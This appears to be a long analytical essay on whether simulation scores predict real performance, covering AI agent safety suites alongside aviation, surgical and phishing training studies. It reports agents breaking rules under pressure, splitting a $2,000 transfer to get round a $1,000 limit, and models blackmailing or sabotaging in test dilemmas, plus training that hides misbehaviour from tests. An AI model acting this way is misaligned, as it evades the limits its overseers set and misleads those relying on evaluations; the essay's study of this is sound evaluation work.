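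A simulation that overstated every model's score equally might still show which cases would cause trouble. Bean and colleagues checked this by plotting people's average score on each case against the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one case than on another, people did too, on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action. For naming conditions they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model, but they don't support using simulated scores to predict people's scores.

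The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Ten runs with the same simulated patient gave little more information than one, as with the vendor's ten rewordings of one template.

The real participants were also playing a role, and someone with an actual headache might describe it better, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that simulated users can make a system look safer than it is with real people.

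### Whether realism scores can be trusted

To improve simulated users, developers need a way to tell good ones from bad. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether the existing measures of realism give a simulated user a lower score when it has been deliberately damaged. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as apps and designs. For each session, they ran a normal simulated user and one with a planted fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal, revealing every requirement at the start, or approving broken work.

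Measures adapted from three earlier studies detected five or six of the ten faults. The measures from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study of τ-Bench detected none, perhaps because they compare groups of users and were not designed to track one user's goal. No measure detected a simulated user who favoured a particular agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores even rose when the simulated users were told to accept broken work.

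Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults. But they designed both the faults and the measures, so, as with Zabolotnii's gate, faults designed by someone else would be a harder test. None of the six simulators they compared came first on every criterion, and the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

For an auditor, approval of broken work is the most worrying of these faults. If a suite relies on a simulated colleague to approve risky steps, an overly agreeable one will let through actions that a real colleague would stop, making the system look less safe than it is. If the suite instead counts the colleague's complaints as evidence of harm, an overly agreeable colleague will complain too little, and the system will look safer than it is.

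### Tools that only seem to work

The scripted tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) update a record in the computer's memory and return an invented reply. Developers can also have a language model make up the replies, as OpenAI does when it replays past work with a new model.

Suppose the vendor's agent calls a payments tool to send £400 to a supplier. The emulating model receives a description of the tool, the details of the call and a record of what has happened so far. It writes what a payments system might return, such as a confirmation number and a new balance. There is no real payments system, so the vendor can add a tool just by describing it. But the emulating model has to remain consistent. If it later reports a balance that doesn't reflect the £400 payment, the agent might detect that the bank is fake, or it might pay the supplier twice, which it would not have done with a real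 bank.

According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu was the first suite to work this way, and a test takes about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be genuine risks. The other 31.2%, which Li and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the share of reported failures that were not genuine, rather than the share of safe runs that were reported as failures. Neither figure measures how many real failures the emulation missed. ToolEmu also has an adversarial mode, which *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes as setting up conditions that make the agent more likely to fail. This mode helps to find faults, but by design it raises the measured rate of harm.

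An emulated tool can still be more informative than a real one from a different environment. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, found that emulation based on records of a particular environment predicted measured safety there with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for tests that ran real tools in a different environment. The vendor might therefore learn more by emulating a customer's systems well than by testing on real software the customer doesn't use.

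When no tool runs, the scorer has to guess what each call would have done. *Lumen-bench* (2026) illustrates how the scorer can overestimate or underestimate harm. A call to filter out job candidates by a field that does not exist looks harmful but would change nothing. An agent might write a careful refusal and then delete the file anyway. *Lumen-bench*'s remedy is to save the calls, run them afterwards on an imitation of the system and see what changes.

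A tool's name can matter as much as its behaviour. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could finish the job. On its measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when that tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a bland one, even though the tool did the same thing and its description carried the same warnings. In one pair of names, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Tools in real office software usually have names like the second, so a suite that gives harmful tools alarming names will make some agents look much safer than they are.

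Removing the tools altogether and asking the model what it would do has a similar effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models the same requests to transfer money, with and without a working transfer tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. With the tool, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Without it, Llama never gave advice that broke them. When asked to move $2,000, one model refused without the tool but made two $1,000 transfers with it. A gate that checks each payment separately against a limit, like the simple rule suggested earlier for the vendor, would allow both.

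The paper's abstract reports that models without tools complied perfectly, but its results show that Mistral 7B gave improper advice in up to 18% of cases for some kinds of request. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without a tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. It does establish that a model's answers are a poor predictor of its actions.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley also tried to separate attempted violations from completed ones. For requests that involved arithmetic, they report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% when the software allowed them. This gap is hard to explain, since nothing stopped the transfers in the second condition. It may not be real, because 41% is exactly half of 82%, which could happen if the same 41 violations were divided by 50 cases in one calculation and 100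 in the other.

Greater realism can raise some measures and lower others. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) made an agent's simulated surroundings more lifelike in 30 cases. A combined harm score rose from 82.1 to 85.9 out of 100, although one of its two parts fell.

### A world that waits

In most suites, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. In real use, emails keep arriving, and a colleague may withdraw an approval after the agent has read it but before the agent pays the invoice.

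In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that steered a simulated robot through city streets. In one version, pedestrians and vehicles froze while the model chose its next move, and in the other they kept moving. The models reached their destinations about equally often, in 91.3% of runs in the frozen version and 94.1% in the other, but the share of runs without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7% in the moving version.

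| Collisions per run | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| While the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| While the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Total | 3.31 | 40.68 |

*Average collisions on the most crowded streets*

The twelvefold rise in total collisions probably exaggerates the danger, because most happened while the robot was waiting for a decision, and real pedestrians tend to walk around a stationary robot. Collisions during the robot's own moves, which roughly doubled, are a better measure of acting on an outdated picture. That comparison is also imperfect, because the instructions for the moving world encouraged shorter moves, which require more decisions.

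The models' ranking also changed. The model with the fewest collisions in the frozen world no longer had the fewest in the moving one, and another went from relatively few to the most. When Xu and colleagues had the models reason for longer than usual in the moving world, collisions during moves fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0. A suite that pauses the world while a model reasons would record the better decisions but miss the collisions caused by the delay.

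A test of office work can include the passage of time. *ARE* (2025) describes a simulated environment with apps such as email and shopping, in which new events arrive while the agent is busy. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that runs in it, can pause the environment while a model answers and then move the clock forward by the time the answer took, so a slow model is still at a disadvantage. But it measures capability rather than safety. If a simulated office stood still while the agent worked, approvals would not go out of date and files would not change, which would probably make the agent look safer. Colleagues would also have no chance to notice a mistake and stop it, so the net effect on how safe the agent looks is uncertain.

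### Pressure

Invented tasks are often easier to finish within the rules than real ones, which can involve tight deadlines and approved methods that stop working. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, first made two mild changes to a travel-planning benchmark. They extended tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, and made the tools return occasional errors. Both changes led agents to break more rules, though nobody had asked them to.

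Researchers added strict rules to several benchmarks and set goals that conflicted with those rules. In one example, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. In the same situation without the urgent wording, it apologised and refused.

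Under high pressure, the average share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while the share of goals it achieved rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69% to 47%, and it also achieved fewer goals. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan did not help. GPT-4o could therefore score higher under pressure on a suite that rewards finished tasks, even though it followed fewer rules.

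*PropensityBench* gave models a harmful tool and a safe one that always returned an error, then pressured them with increasingly insistent messages about deadlines, shortages or other incentives. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time.

Leaving pressure out of a suite thus tends to make an agent look safer than it is, but a suite full of pressure can understate its safety just as badly. Jiang and Tang call their results a conservative lower bound, since their agents faced only written urgency and no real money or lives were at stake. Yet they also built tasks that, unlike most office work, made breaking a rule the most obvious way to succeed, and some had no permitted solution.

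How much this matters depends on how often real tasks reach a dead end. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks and 40% of dead ends. A suite with no dead ends would give a rate of 5%, and one made up half of dead ends would give 22.5%. In an office where 2% of tasks are dead ends, the true rate would be 5.7%. An auditor who knew the office's share of dead ends could correct the suite's score, provided the suite included some dead ends and gave separate results for them. The vendor could estimate that share only from records of its customers' real work.

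## Trials of simulator training

The strongest evidence usually offered for simulation comes from trials in which people practise in a simulator and then do the real task. In many of these trials, the people who had practised did better at it than those who had not. But certification requires simulator scores to predict real performance, and a difference between group averages does not establish that they do.

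### Hours saved in the aircraft

Flight schools measure transfer with the transfer effectiveness ratio, the number of aircraft hours that each simulator hour saves. Suppose one group trains only in the aircraft and needs C hours to reach a set standard. A second group first spends S hours in a simulator and then needs E hours in the aircraft. The ratio is

(C − E) / S.

*Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006) describes a US Army study in which nine hours in a fairly basic helicopter simulator replaced 7.8 hours in the aircraft. Each simulator hour therefore replaced 0.87 aircraft hours, so the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 87% of an hour in the helicopter. Researchers also calculate this ratio from attempts at a manoeuvre instead of hours, and by that measure the Army study's ratio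 was 0.55 across eight manoeuvres.

Macchiarella and colleagues ran a trial with 38 beginners. Eighteen trained entirely in a Cessna. The other 20 did 60% of their training in a Cessna cockpit on the ground, with a wraparound screen but no motion, and had to master each task there before trying it in the air. This second group then needed an average of 5.1 attempts to land the real aircraft to standard, compared with 20.8 for the first. They needed fewer attempts on average in 33 of the trial's 34 tasks, and the reduction was statistically significant in 18.

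The ratios varied widely. Each simulated landing saved 2.1 real ones, while each simulated attempt at flying straight and level by instruments saved only 0.09. Diverting to another airfield had a ratio of −0.02, which means practically no transfer. Macchiarella and colleagues suggested that the simulator's detailed scenery around the home airport helped with landings, and that its lack of landmarks elsewhere made diversions hard to learn. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

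Some of the trial's gains were probably smaller than reported. The students' own instructors recorded the attempts, so they knew who had trained in the simulator. The researchers also replaced missing data, nearly 10% of the total, with group averages. This made the students in each group look more alike than they were, so a difference between the groups was easier to detect.

Military research has produced similar results. Hays, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) found 247 reports on flight simulators, but could combine the results of only 26 experiments in their meta-analysis. Nineteen involved jets and seven involved helicopters, according to *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020). Jet pilots consistently benefited from adding simulator practice to their aircraft training, but there were too few helicopter experiments to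 support a conclusion.

### Which kinds of realism help

Research on motion suggests that fidelity, the closeness of a simulation to the real setting, is made up of more than one quality, though it is often treated as a single one. Most airline simulators stand on moving legs that tilt and shake the cockpit, and researchers have compared training with the motion on and off.

These trials usually report the result as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within a group. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) reviews two meta-analyses. The first, by Vaden and Hall (2005), combined seven studies and found a d of 0.16 in favour of motion, which was not statistically significant. At that size, the average pilot trained with motion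 would outperform about 56% of those trained without it.

The second, by de Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012), covered 24 studies and separated them by task, pilot experience and where the final test took place.

| Studies included | Effect of training with motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
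| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Aeroplanes, ordinary manoeuvres | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Aeroplanes, disturbances such as gusts or engine failure | 0.84 |
| Helicopters | 0.86 |

*Results of the 2012 meta-analysis, as Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reported them before publication*

Simulator motion seems to help when the aircraft is unstable or something outside the pilot's control disturbs it, but to add little when an experienced pilot flies an ordinary manoeuvre. AVweb's *Simulator Training* quotes the published paper as finding "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft".

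The first two rows matter most for certification. Someone who tested pilots only in the simulator would conclude that motion training was highly effective, since a d of 1.19 puts the average pilot trained with motion ahead of 88% of those trained without it. Tests in real aircraft showed hardly any benefit. Other differences between the studies may explain part of this gap, because no single experiment tested the same pilots both ways. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues complain that the meta-analysis compares "apples with oranges", since its studies span four decades of changing equipment.

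Tests in real aircraft are also scarce. Neal and colleagues found 26 aeroplane studies published since 2004, of which 16 held the final test in a simulator instead of an aircraft, a design known as quasi-transfer. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung report in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that nobody had yet run a true transfer experiment with a commercial airliner, partly because of the cost and the danger. Most tests of whether a repair has made an AI agent safer are also quasi-transfer, because the developer checks the repaired agent in another simulation.

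More realistic practice can produce worse results. Zaal and colleagues describe a trial in which 40 Boeing 747 pilots trained with or without simulator motion and were then all tested with it. Those who trained with motion reacted more slowly with the pedals after an engine failure and followed the approach path less accurately. Zaal and colleagues suggest that the pilots trained without motion had learned to get more information from their instruments. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, who worked on the research programme behind the trial, considered the differences too small to matter in operation. When Zaal and colleagues trained 61 private and other non-airline pilots under four levels of motion, the level affected some measures in every task, but not always in the direction they had predicted.

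Users' impressions of realism are a poor guide to a simulator's value. In one experiment that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cite, pilots reported feeling motion in 86% of runs that had no sideways or rolling motion. In another, which AVweb describes, the simulator sometimes banked the wrong way and none of the participants noticed.

The vendor's suite should therefore be most realistic in whatever affects the decision being tested. A test of whether a gate catches a fraudulent invoice needs consistent supplier records and past payments, but it may not need a realistic calendar. However, an agent behind the gate might recognise the test from an implausible calendar. This problem hardly arises in the motion trials, because pilots always know they are in a simulator.

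### From the simulator to the patient

In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, surgeons work through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. Trainees can practise on a box or virtual-reality simulator. *Randomized Controlled Trials* (Vanderbilt, Grover and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 21 studies that tested whether skills learned on a simulator carry over to an operation. Twelve held the final test on patients and nine on pigs. Most found that simulator practice improved at least some skills.

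One of the larger effects came from a study of only 13 surgical trainees. Some practised on a simulator for up to 40 hours in a week before removing patients' gallbladders. The others made three times as many errors and took 58% longer. By contrast, a ten-minute lesson in steering the camera made no detectable difference among 70 medical students.

Two studies tested three hours of practice on the same virtual-reality surgical simulator and reached different results. In the first, 16 trainees operated on patients, and those who had practised improved more, making fewer errors and fewer wasted movements. In the second, 29 medical students operated on pigs. Practice did not improve their surgery, but their simulator performance predicted how well they operated. If the second study is right, the simulator was useful for assessing students even though it failed to train them.

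Vanderbilt and colleagues conclude that simulation increases patient safety, but the studies they reviewed measured surgeons' speed, errors, movements and overall skill, and did not establish that fewer patients came to harm. The review's entry criteria also allowed non-randomised designs, although its title refers to randomised trials.

Educators often sort evidence about training into four levels, known as the Kirkpatrick model: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether patients do better. In *Simulation-based team training in time-critical clinical presentations*, Weile, Nebsbjerg and colleagues (2021) looked for studies at all four levels in emergency and intensive care, leaving out cardiac arrest and trauma because other reviews had covered them. They found 13 studies from a ten-year period. None was randomised, and nine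 only compared staff before and after the course. Two measured behaviour at work, and none measured what happened to patients. For cardiac arrest, however, Weile and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that team training helped more patients survive to leave hospital.

In September 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues published *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a review of 134 publications. They found that simulation improves knowledge, practical skill and teamwork, but they describe the evidence on patient outcomes such as survival as suggestive and of limited certainty. One pilot study reported a downward trend in infections among patients with implanted heart pumps after staff trained on a simulator, but the reviewers warn against generalising from it. Infection rates also depend on staffing, equipment and how ill the patients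 are.

Like the motion research, the review found that expensive realism matters less than a match with the task. When placing a catheter in a large vein, trainees worked faster and made fewer errors with a simulator that worked like the real procedure than with one that only looked like it. Xu, Yu and colleagues excluded 52 publications because they dealt only with simulation as a test for licences or credentials. Their favourable conclusions are therefore about teaching, and an examiner cannot cite them to support a pass mark.

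### Phishing lessons at work

Computer security has much larger trials. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial of this training with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation.

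The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. It sent everyone one fake email a month, drawn from a set of ten. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups assigned to training than in the control group. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the most tempting email fooled about 31% of its recipients.

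The average covers everyone assigned to training, including people who never clicked and so never saw a lesson. The effect on those who saw one may have been larger, but few of them paid it much attention. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Ho and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why laboratory studies, in which volunteers may spend 15 minutes on a lesson, report larger gains.

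Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who received one but didn't finish it. The lesson may not have caused the difference, because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues point out that completing a plain web page brought no such benefit, which is evidence against the idea that finishers are simply more careful. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing the page required only clicking a button at the bottom, so those who finished the lesson may have been a more conscientious group.

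The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday message before a course and the password message afterwards could see failures drop by 94% even if the course taught nothing. A drop is therefore convincing evidence that a course works only if untrained staff received the same messages and did not improve as much.

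*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that training employees after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant to phishing, and could make them more susceptible.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff to study why the same people keep clicking. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Much of that gap reflected lasting differences between employees. After allowing for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar persuasion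 tactics. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the data cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

All these studies counted clicks on fake emails, so even the randomised trial at UC San Diego Health was a quasi-transfer experiment. It measured whether lessons improved performance in later simulations, but did not test whether they prevented real attacks.

### Agents that practise on the test

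Developers also use scenario suites for practice. The vendor turned its 60 scenarios into practice material when it started repairing the gate to pass them. The trials with people give some reason to expect part of the improvement to carry over to real use, especially where real cases resemble the practised ones. An experiment on AI models shows how a test can lose its value when it is used for practice.

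In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of an assistant behaving well in them. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning.

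Kutasov and colleagues also trained a version of the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, and the training set was about a tenth of the size. The test score improved about as much, but this version did better than the others on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on close copies of a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their audit was itself a simulation, so we cannot tell from the experiment how any of the versions would behave in real use.

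The vendor could still measure whether its repairs transferred, much as a flight school would, by running the original and repaired gates on the same sample of unsafe actions from real offices. Suppose the original let through 40 of 1,000 and the repaired gate let through 20. The repairs would have halved the failure rate, a large training effect, but the remaining 2% would still exceed a certificate's limit of 1%. You could not detect this from the repaired gate's perfect score on the practised scenarios.

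## Follow-up studies: do simulator scores predict later performance?

The most direct way to find a test's predictive validity is a follow-up study. Researchers score many people or products in simulation, then measure how each performs in real use. The vendor has only one gate, but a group of vendors could run such a study together. Researchers in medicine and aviation have run these studies for decades, though many don't measure performance in everyday work.

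### What a correlation means for a pass mark

Most of these studies report a correlation, where 0 means no relationship, 1 means perfect prediction, and negative values mean that high scorers do worse. It is hard to tell from the correlation alone how useful a pass mark would be. Suppose 100 vendors each submit a gate for certification, and the examiner fails the 20 gates with the lowest scores. The 20 that later perform worst in offices count as "poor". If scores and real performance both follow bell curves, the results depend on the correlation as follows.

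| Correlation | Poor gates caught, out of 20 | Share of certified gates that are poor | Gates the examiner must fail to catch 18 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 17% | 79 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 13% | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 18 |

*What a pass mark achieves with 100 gates, 20 of them poor*

At a correlation of 0.3, the examiner catches a third of the poor gates, compared with a fifth by picking at random. At 0.6, which would be a good result by the standards of the studies below, the examiner still certifies half of the poor gates. Raising the pass mark enough to catch 18 of the 20 poor gates would also mean failing 42 acceptable ones.

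"Poor" here only means worse than the others. The worst fifth of gates may be good enough for any office if all the gates are excellent, and even the best gate may be unsafe if they are all bad. A correlation describes how well a test ranks the gates, so the examiner can't set the pass mark from it alone.

### How follow-up studies go wrong

Researchers can often follow only the candidates who passed. This narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation, so the test looks weaker than it is. For example, if the true correlation across 100 gates is 0.6, it will be about 0.50 among the best 80 and about 0.41 among the best 50. A customer can avoid this problem by also running rejected gates in the background, where they record their verdicts on real tool calls but block nothing. Aviation researchers can't do the same, because nobody would let a failed pilot fly passengers.

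Noise in the outcome has the same effect. A gate that misses one unsafe request in 1,000 will handle 500 unsafe requests without a failure 61% of the time, and a gate that misses two in 1,000 will do so 37% of the time. After a month at one office, the two may have identical records, and then even a perfect test could not predict a difference between those records.

Unequal exposure can distort a study in either direction. Suppose one antivirus program misses 1% of malicious files and another misses 2%. If users of the second program encounter half as many malicious files, both groups will have the same number of infections. Researchers can also count only the failures in service that somebody notices, so a customer who reads every log may report more failures than a careless customer with a worse gate.

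Other faults make a test look more predictive than it is. Knowing the earlier score can bias the person who judges the later performance. A follow-up after only a few days gives people little time to forget what they practised, and gives an agent's developer little time to change the model. Because faults can raise or lower the published correlation, readers can't assume that the true correlation is higher.

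### Clinicians

Medicine has the most follow-up evidence. Reviewers who searched the literature up to February 2013 found 33 studies, with 1,203 participants, that compared simulation scores with results from patient care. Twenty-four included doctors in postgraduate training. The pooled correlations were as follows.

| What researchers measured at work | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
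|---|---|---|---|
| How the clinician behaved | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long the clinician took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to the patient | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

*Simulation scores and later results in patient care*

Under the same assumptions as before, failing the lowest-scoring fifth would catch about 44% of the clinicians who behave worst at work, but only about 30% of those whose patients do worst. The confidence interval for patient outcomes includes the possibility of no relationship.

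The correlation falls as the outcome moves further from what the simulator tested. A surgeon's technique in the simulator resembles their technique in the operating theatre, but a patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the nurses and the patient's age. These other factors would weaken the correlation even if the simulator measured technique perfectly. However, the three figures come from partly different sets of studies, and only five of those studies measured patient outcomes, so the true decline could be smaller or larger than it looks.

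The studies were also small, averaging about 36 participants. If a single study of that size found a correlation of 0.51, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.72. Much of the validity evidence consisted of correlations alone. Thirteen studies examined whether the parts of a test gave consistent results, and one examined the consequences of using the test. The reviewers concluded that tools with established validity evidence may replace workplace assessment for selected procedural skills. Three tools had large pooled correlations and favourable but incomplete evidence of other kinds.

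That is narrower than the claim that simulation predicts good doctoring. Evidence that supports using a tool to score one procedure does not carry over to another tool, or to the same tool with another procedure. Case specificity adds to the problem, because a doctor's performance in one simulated emergency may be a poor predictor of how they will handle the next.

In one keyhole surgery study that Vanderbilt and colleagues reviewed, simulator scores predicted how well students operated on pigs. Even this favourable result does not show that the scores predict performance on patients.

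### Pilots

Few studies compare a pilot's simulator score with later flying, and one of the most detailed is more than fifty years old. In *Effects of Ground-Based Aircraft Simulator Motion Conditions upon Prediction of Pilot Proficiency*, Koonce (1974) had 90 pilots fly a mission of ten manoeuvres in a simulator on two days, then fly the same mission in a light twin-engine aircraft. Two trained observers on each flight recorded errors on detailed scales. The three groups of 30 pilots differed only in how the simulator moved.

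The total error score from the second simulator flight correlated with the score in the aircraft at 0.48 in the group whose simulator did not move, 0.49 in the group with motion that started with each change and then faded, and 0.72 in the group with sustained motion. Koonce concluded that sustained motion gave the best prediction. With 30 pilots in each group, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance, although Koonce did find that sustained motion had a significant advantage over fading motion on the manoeuvres flown by instruments.

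Thirty of the pilots flew the aircraft a second time, and their two flights correlated at 0.65, so nobody should expect a simulator to predict a flight much better than that. Dividing each simulator correlation by the square root of 0.65 corrects for the noise in a single flight, and gives about 0.60 for the two weaker conditions and 0.90 for the strongest. The corrected figures are rough, but they suit licensing better, because an examiner wants to know how someone generally flies. The pilots' own confidence predicted their performance in the aircraft much less well, with a correlation of about 0.22.

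The conditions of this experiment made later performance easier to predict. The pilots repeated the same mission, usually after two or three days, and sometimes with one of the same observers. Koonce noticed that scores from consecutive days tended to agree slightly more when the same observer had recorded both.

A later experiment with a real licensing check gave a far worse result. In *The Effectiveness of a Personal Computer Aviation Training Device* (2005), Taylor, Talleur and colleagues gave 75 pilots an instrument proficiency check, which tests whether a pilot can fly by instruments alone. A third took it on a desktop computer trainer, a third in a more elaborate flight training device, and a third in an aeroplane. Within two weeks, all 75 repeated the check in an aeroplane with a different instructor who did not know their first results.

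| | Passed second check | Failed second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first check | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Failed first check | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 75 |

*Results of the two checks, for all three groups together*

Of the pilots who passed the first check, 58% passed the second, compared with 55% of those who failed the first (a correlation of 0.03). Of the 33 pilots who failed the second check, 23 (70%) had also failed the first, but the first check's failure rate among all pilots was nearly as high, at 68%.

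Taylor and colleagues nevertheless found compelling evidence for allowing these checks on the desktop trainer, because pass rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In the aeroplane, 24% of pilots passed the first check, compared with 36% on each of the two ground devices. But two tests can have the same pass rate and still pass different pilots. The groups were also too small to establish that the pass rates were equal. With 25 pilots in each, a gap of 12 percentage points is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about −13 to +37 points.

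The check may be more at fault than the trainers. If one aeroplane check cannot predict another, no simulator check will predict it either. A third of the pilots took both checks in an aeroplane, but Taylor and colleagues do not report separately how well the first result predicted the second for them. The results could have been unstable because few of the pilots had flown any of the machines before the study, two instructors may have applied the standard differently, and the first check gave everyone practice for the second. The overall pass rate rose from 32% on the first check to 56% on the second.

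Taylor and colleagues also mention a finding from an earlier experiment that is closer to the vendor's position. Fifty-nine pilots whose instrument privileges had lapsed regained them by passing a check in a ground trainer. When they took the check in an aeroplane soon afterwards, 37 of them (63%) failed. Researchers can't calculate a correlation from these pilots because all of them had passed the first test, but the failure rate would still alarm a buyer of certificates.

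### When everyone passes

The US Air Force met the same problem when it trained boom operators, who steer the fuel pipe from a tanker to another aircraft in flight. Noble's *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment* describes a 1982 study by Laughery, Ditzian and Houtman. One group of trainees practised refuelling a fighter jet in a simulator, where instructors judged them all qualified. In the air, 10 of the 19 with recorded results qualified, compared with 2 of 10 trainees who had attended only a briefing.

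Noble takes this as clear evidence that the simulator taught the skill but could not predict who had learned it. The conclusion about prediction is sound, since the nine who were not ready had passed on the simulator along with the ten who were. The teaching benefit is less certain, since a gap as wide as 10 of 19 against 2 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The same trainees also refuelled a large cargo aircraft, and everyone with a recorded result qualified, with or without simulator practice. Noble calls the simulator's predictions for this task 100% valid in one place, but says in another that nobody could determine their validity. The second statement is right, because correctly predicting that everyone will pass an easy task doesn't show that a simulator predicts performance well. The vendor's 60 clean scenarios might have been similarly easy.

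Modern records could settle some of these questions, but researchers have not always asked them. Judy (2018), in *A Study of Flight Simulation Training Time*, used records of nearly 700 student pilots on the US Navy's T-45C training jet to test whether hours in the simulator predicted the Naval Standard Score, a summary of a student's marks in training. The hours did not predict the score at either the intermediate or the advanced stage. This result is weak evidence about simulator scores, because Judy did not use them as predictors. The course also largely fixes the hours, so they varied little. Intermediate students averaged 85 hours, with a standard deviation of about six.

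Hours in the aircraft did predict the score, but each extra hour went with a score 0.61 points lower among intermediate students and 0.19 points higher among advanced students. Judy later describes the relationship as positive at both stages and suggests that training in the aircraft works better. The intermediate result is more likely due to instructors giving extra flights to students who are struggling. The Navy's records also contain marks for individual simulator and aircraft exercises. Comparing each student's simulator marks with later aircraft marks would be a much more direct test and would need no new flights.

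A smaller study did make that comparison. According to Judy, Koglbauer, Riesel and Braunstingl (2016) trained 61 beginners and found that instructors' grades in the simulator correlated with performance on a later test in the aircraft. Judy does not give the size of the correlation, but it would have to be at least about 0.33 to reach the reported significance level if the analysis included all 61 students.

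All of these aviation studies end with a test flight, a check or a mark in training. They don't show how the pilots flew on an ordinary working day, when nobody was grading them. The doctors in China did much worse under those conditions than in hypothetical cases.

### Cyber defence

Team exercises in cyber defence produce many scores, but researchers have mostly used them to study what makes a team score well. A NATO cyber defence centre runs one of the largest exercises, Locked Shields, every year. Teams defend virtual copies of critical infrastructure against live attacks while handling legal questions and the press. About 4,000 experts from more than 40 nations took part in 2024.

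Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, interviewed members of defending teams from that exercise and compared their methods with the official scores. The successful teams used automation well, coordinated in a structured but flexible way, and balanced preventing attacks with detecting and responding to them. Tammsoo evaluated only four teams in detail. Four teams can finish in 24 orders, so a trait unrelated to performance has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the final ranking exactly. Interviewers can ask about dozens of traits, so some may match by chance.

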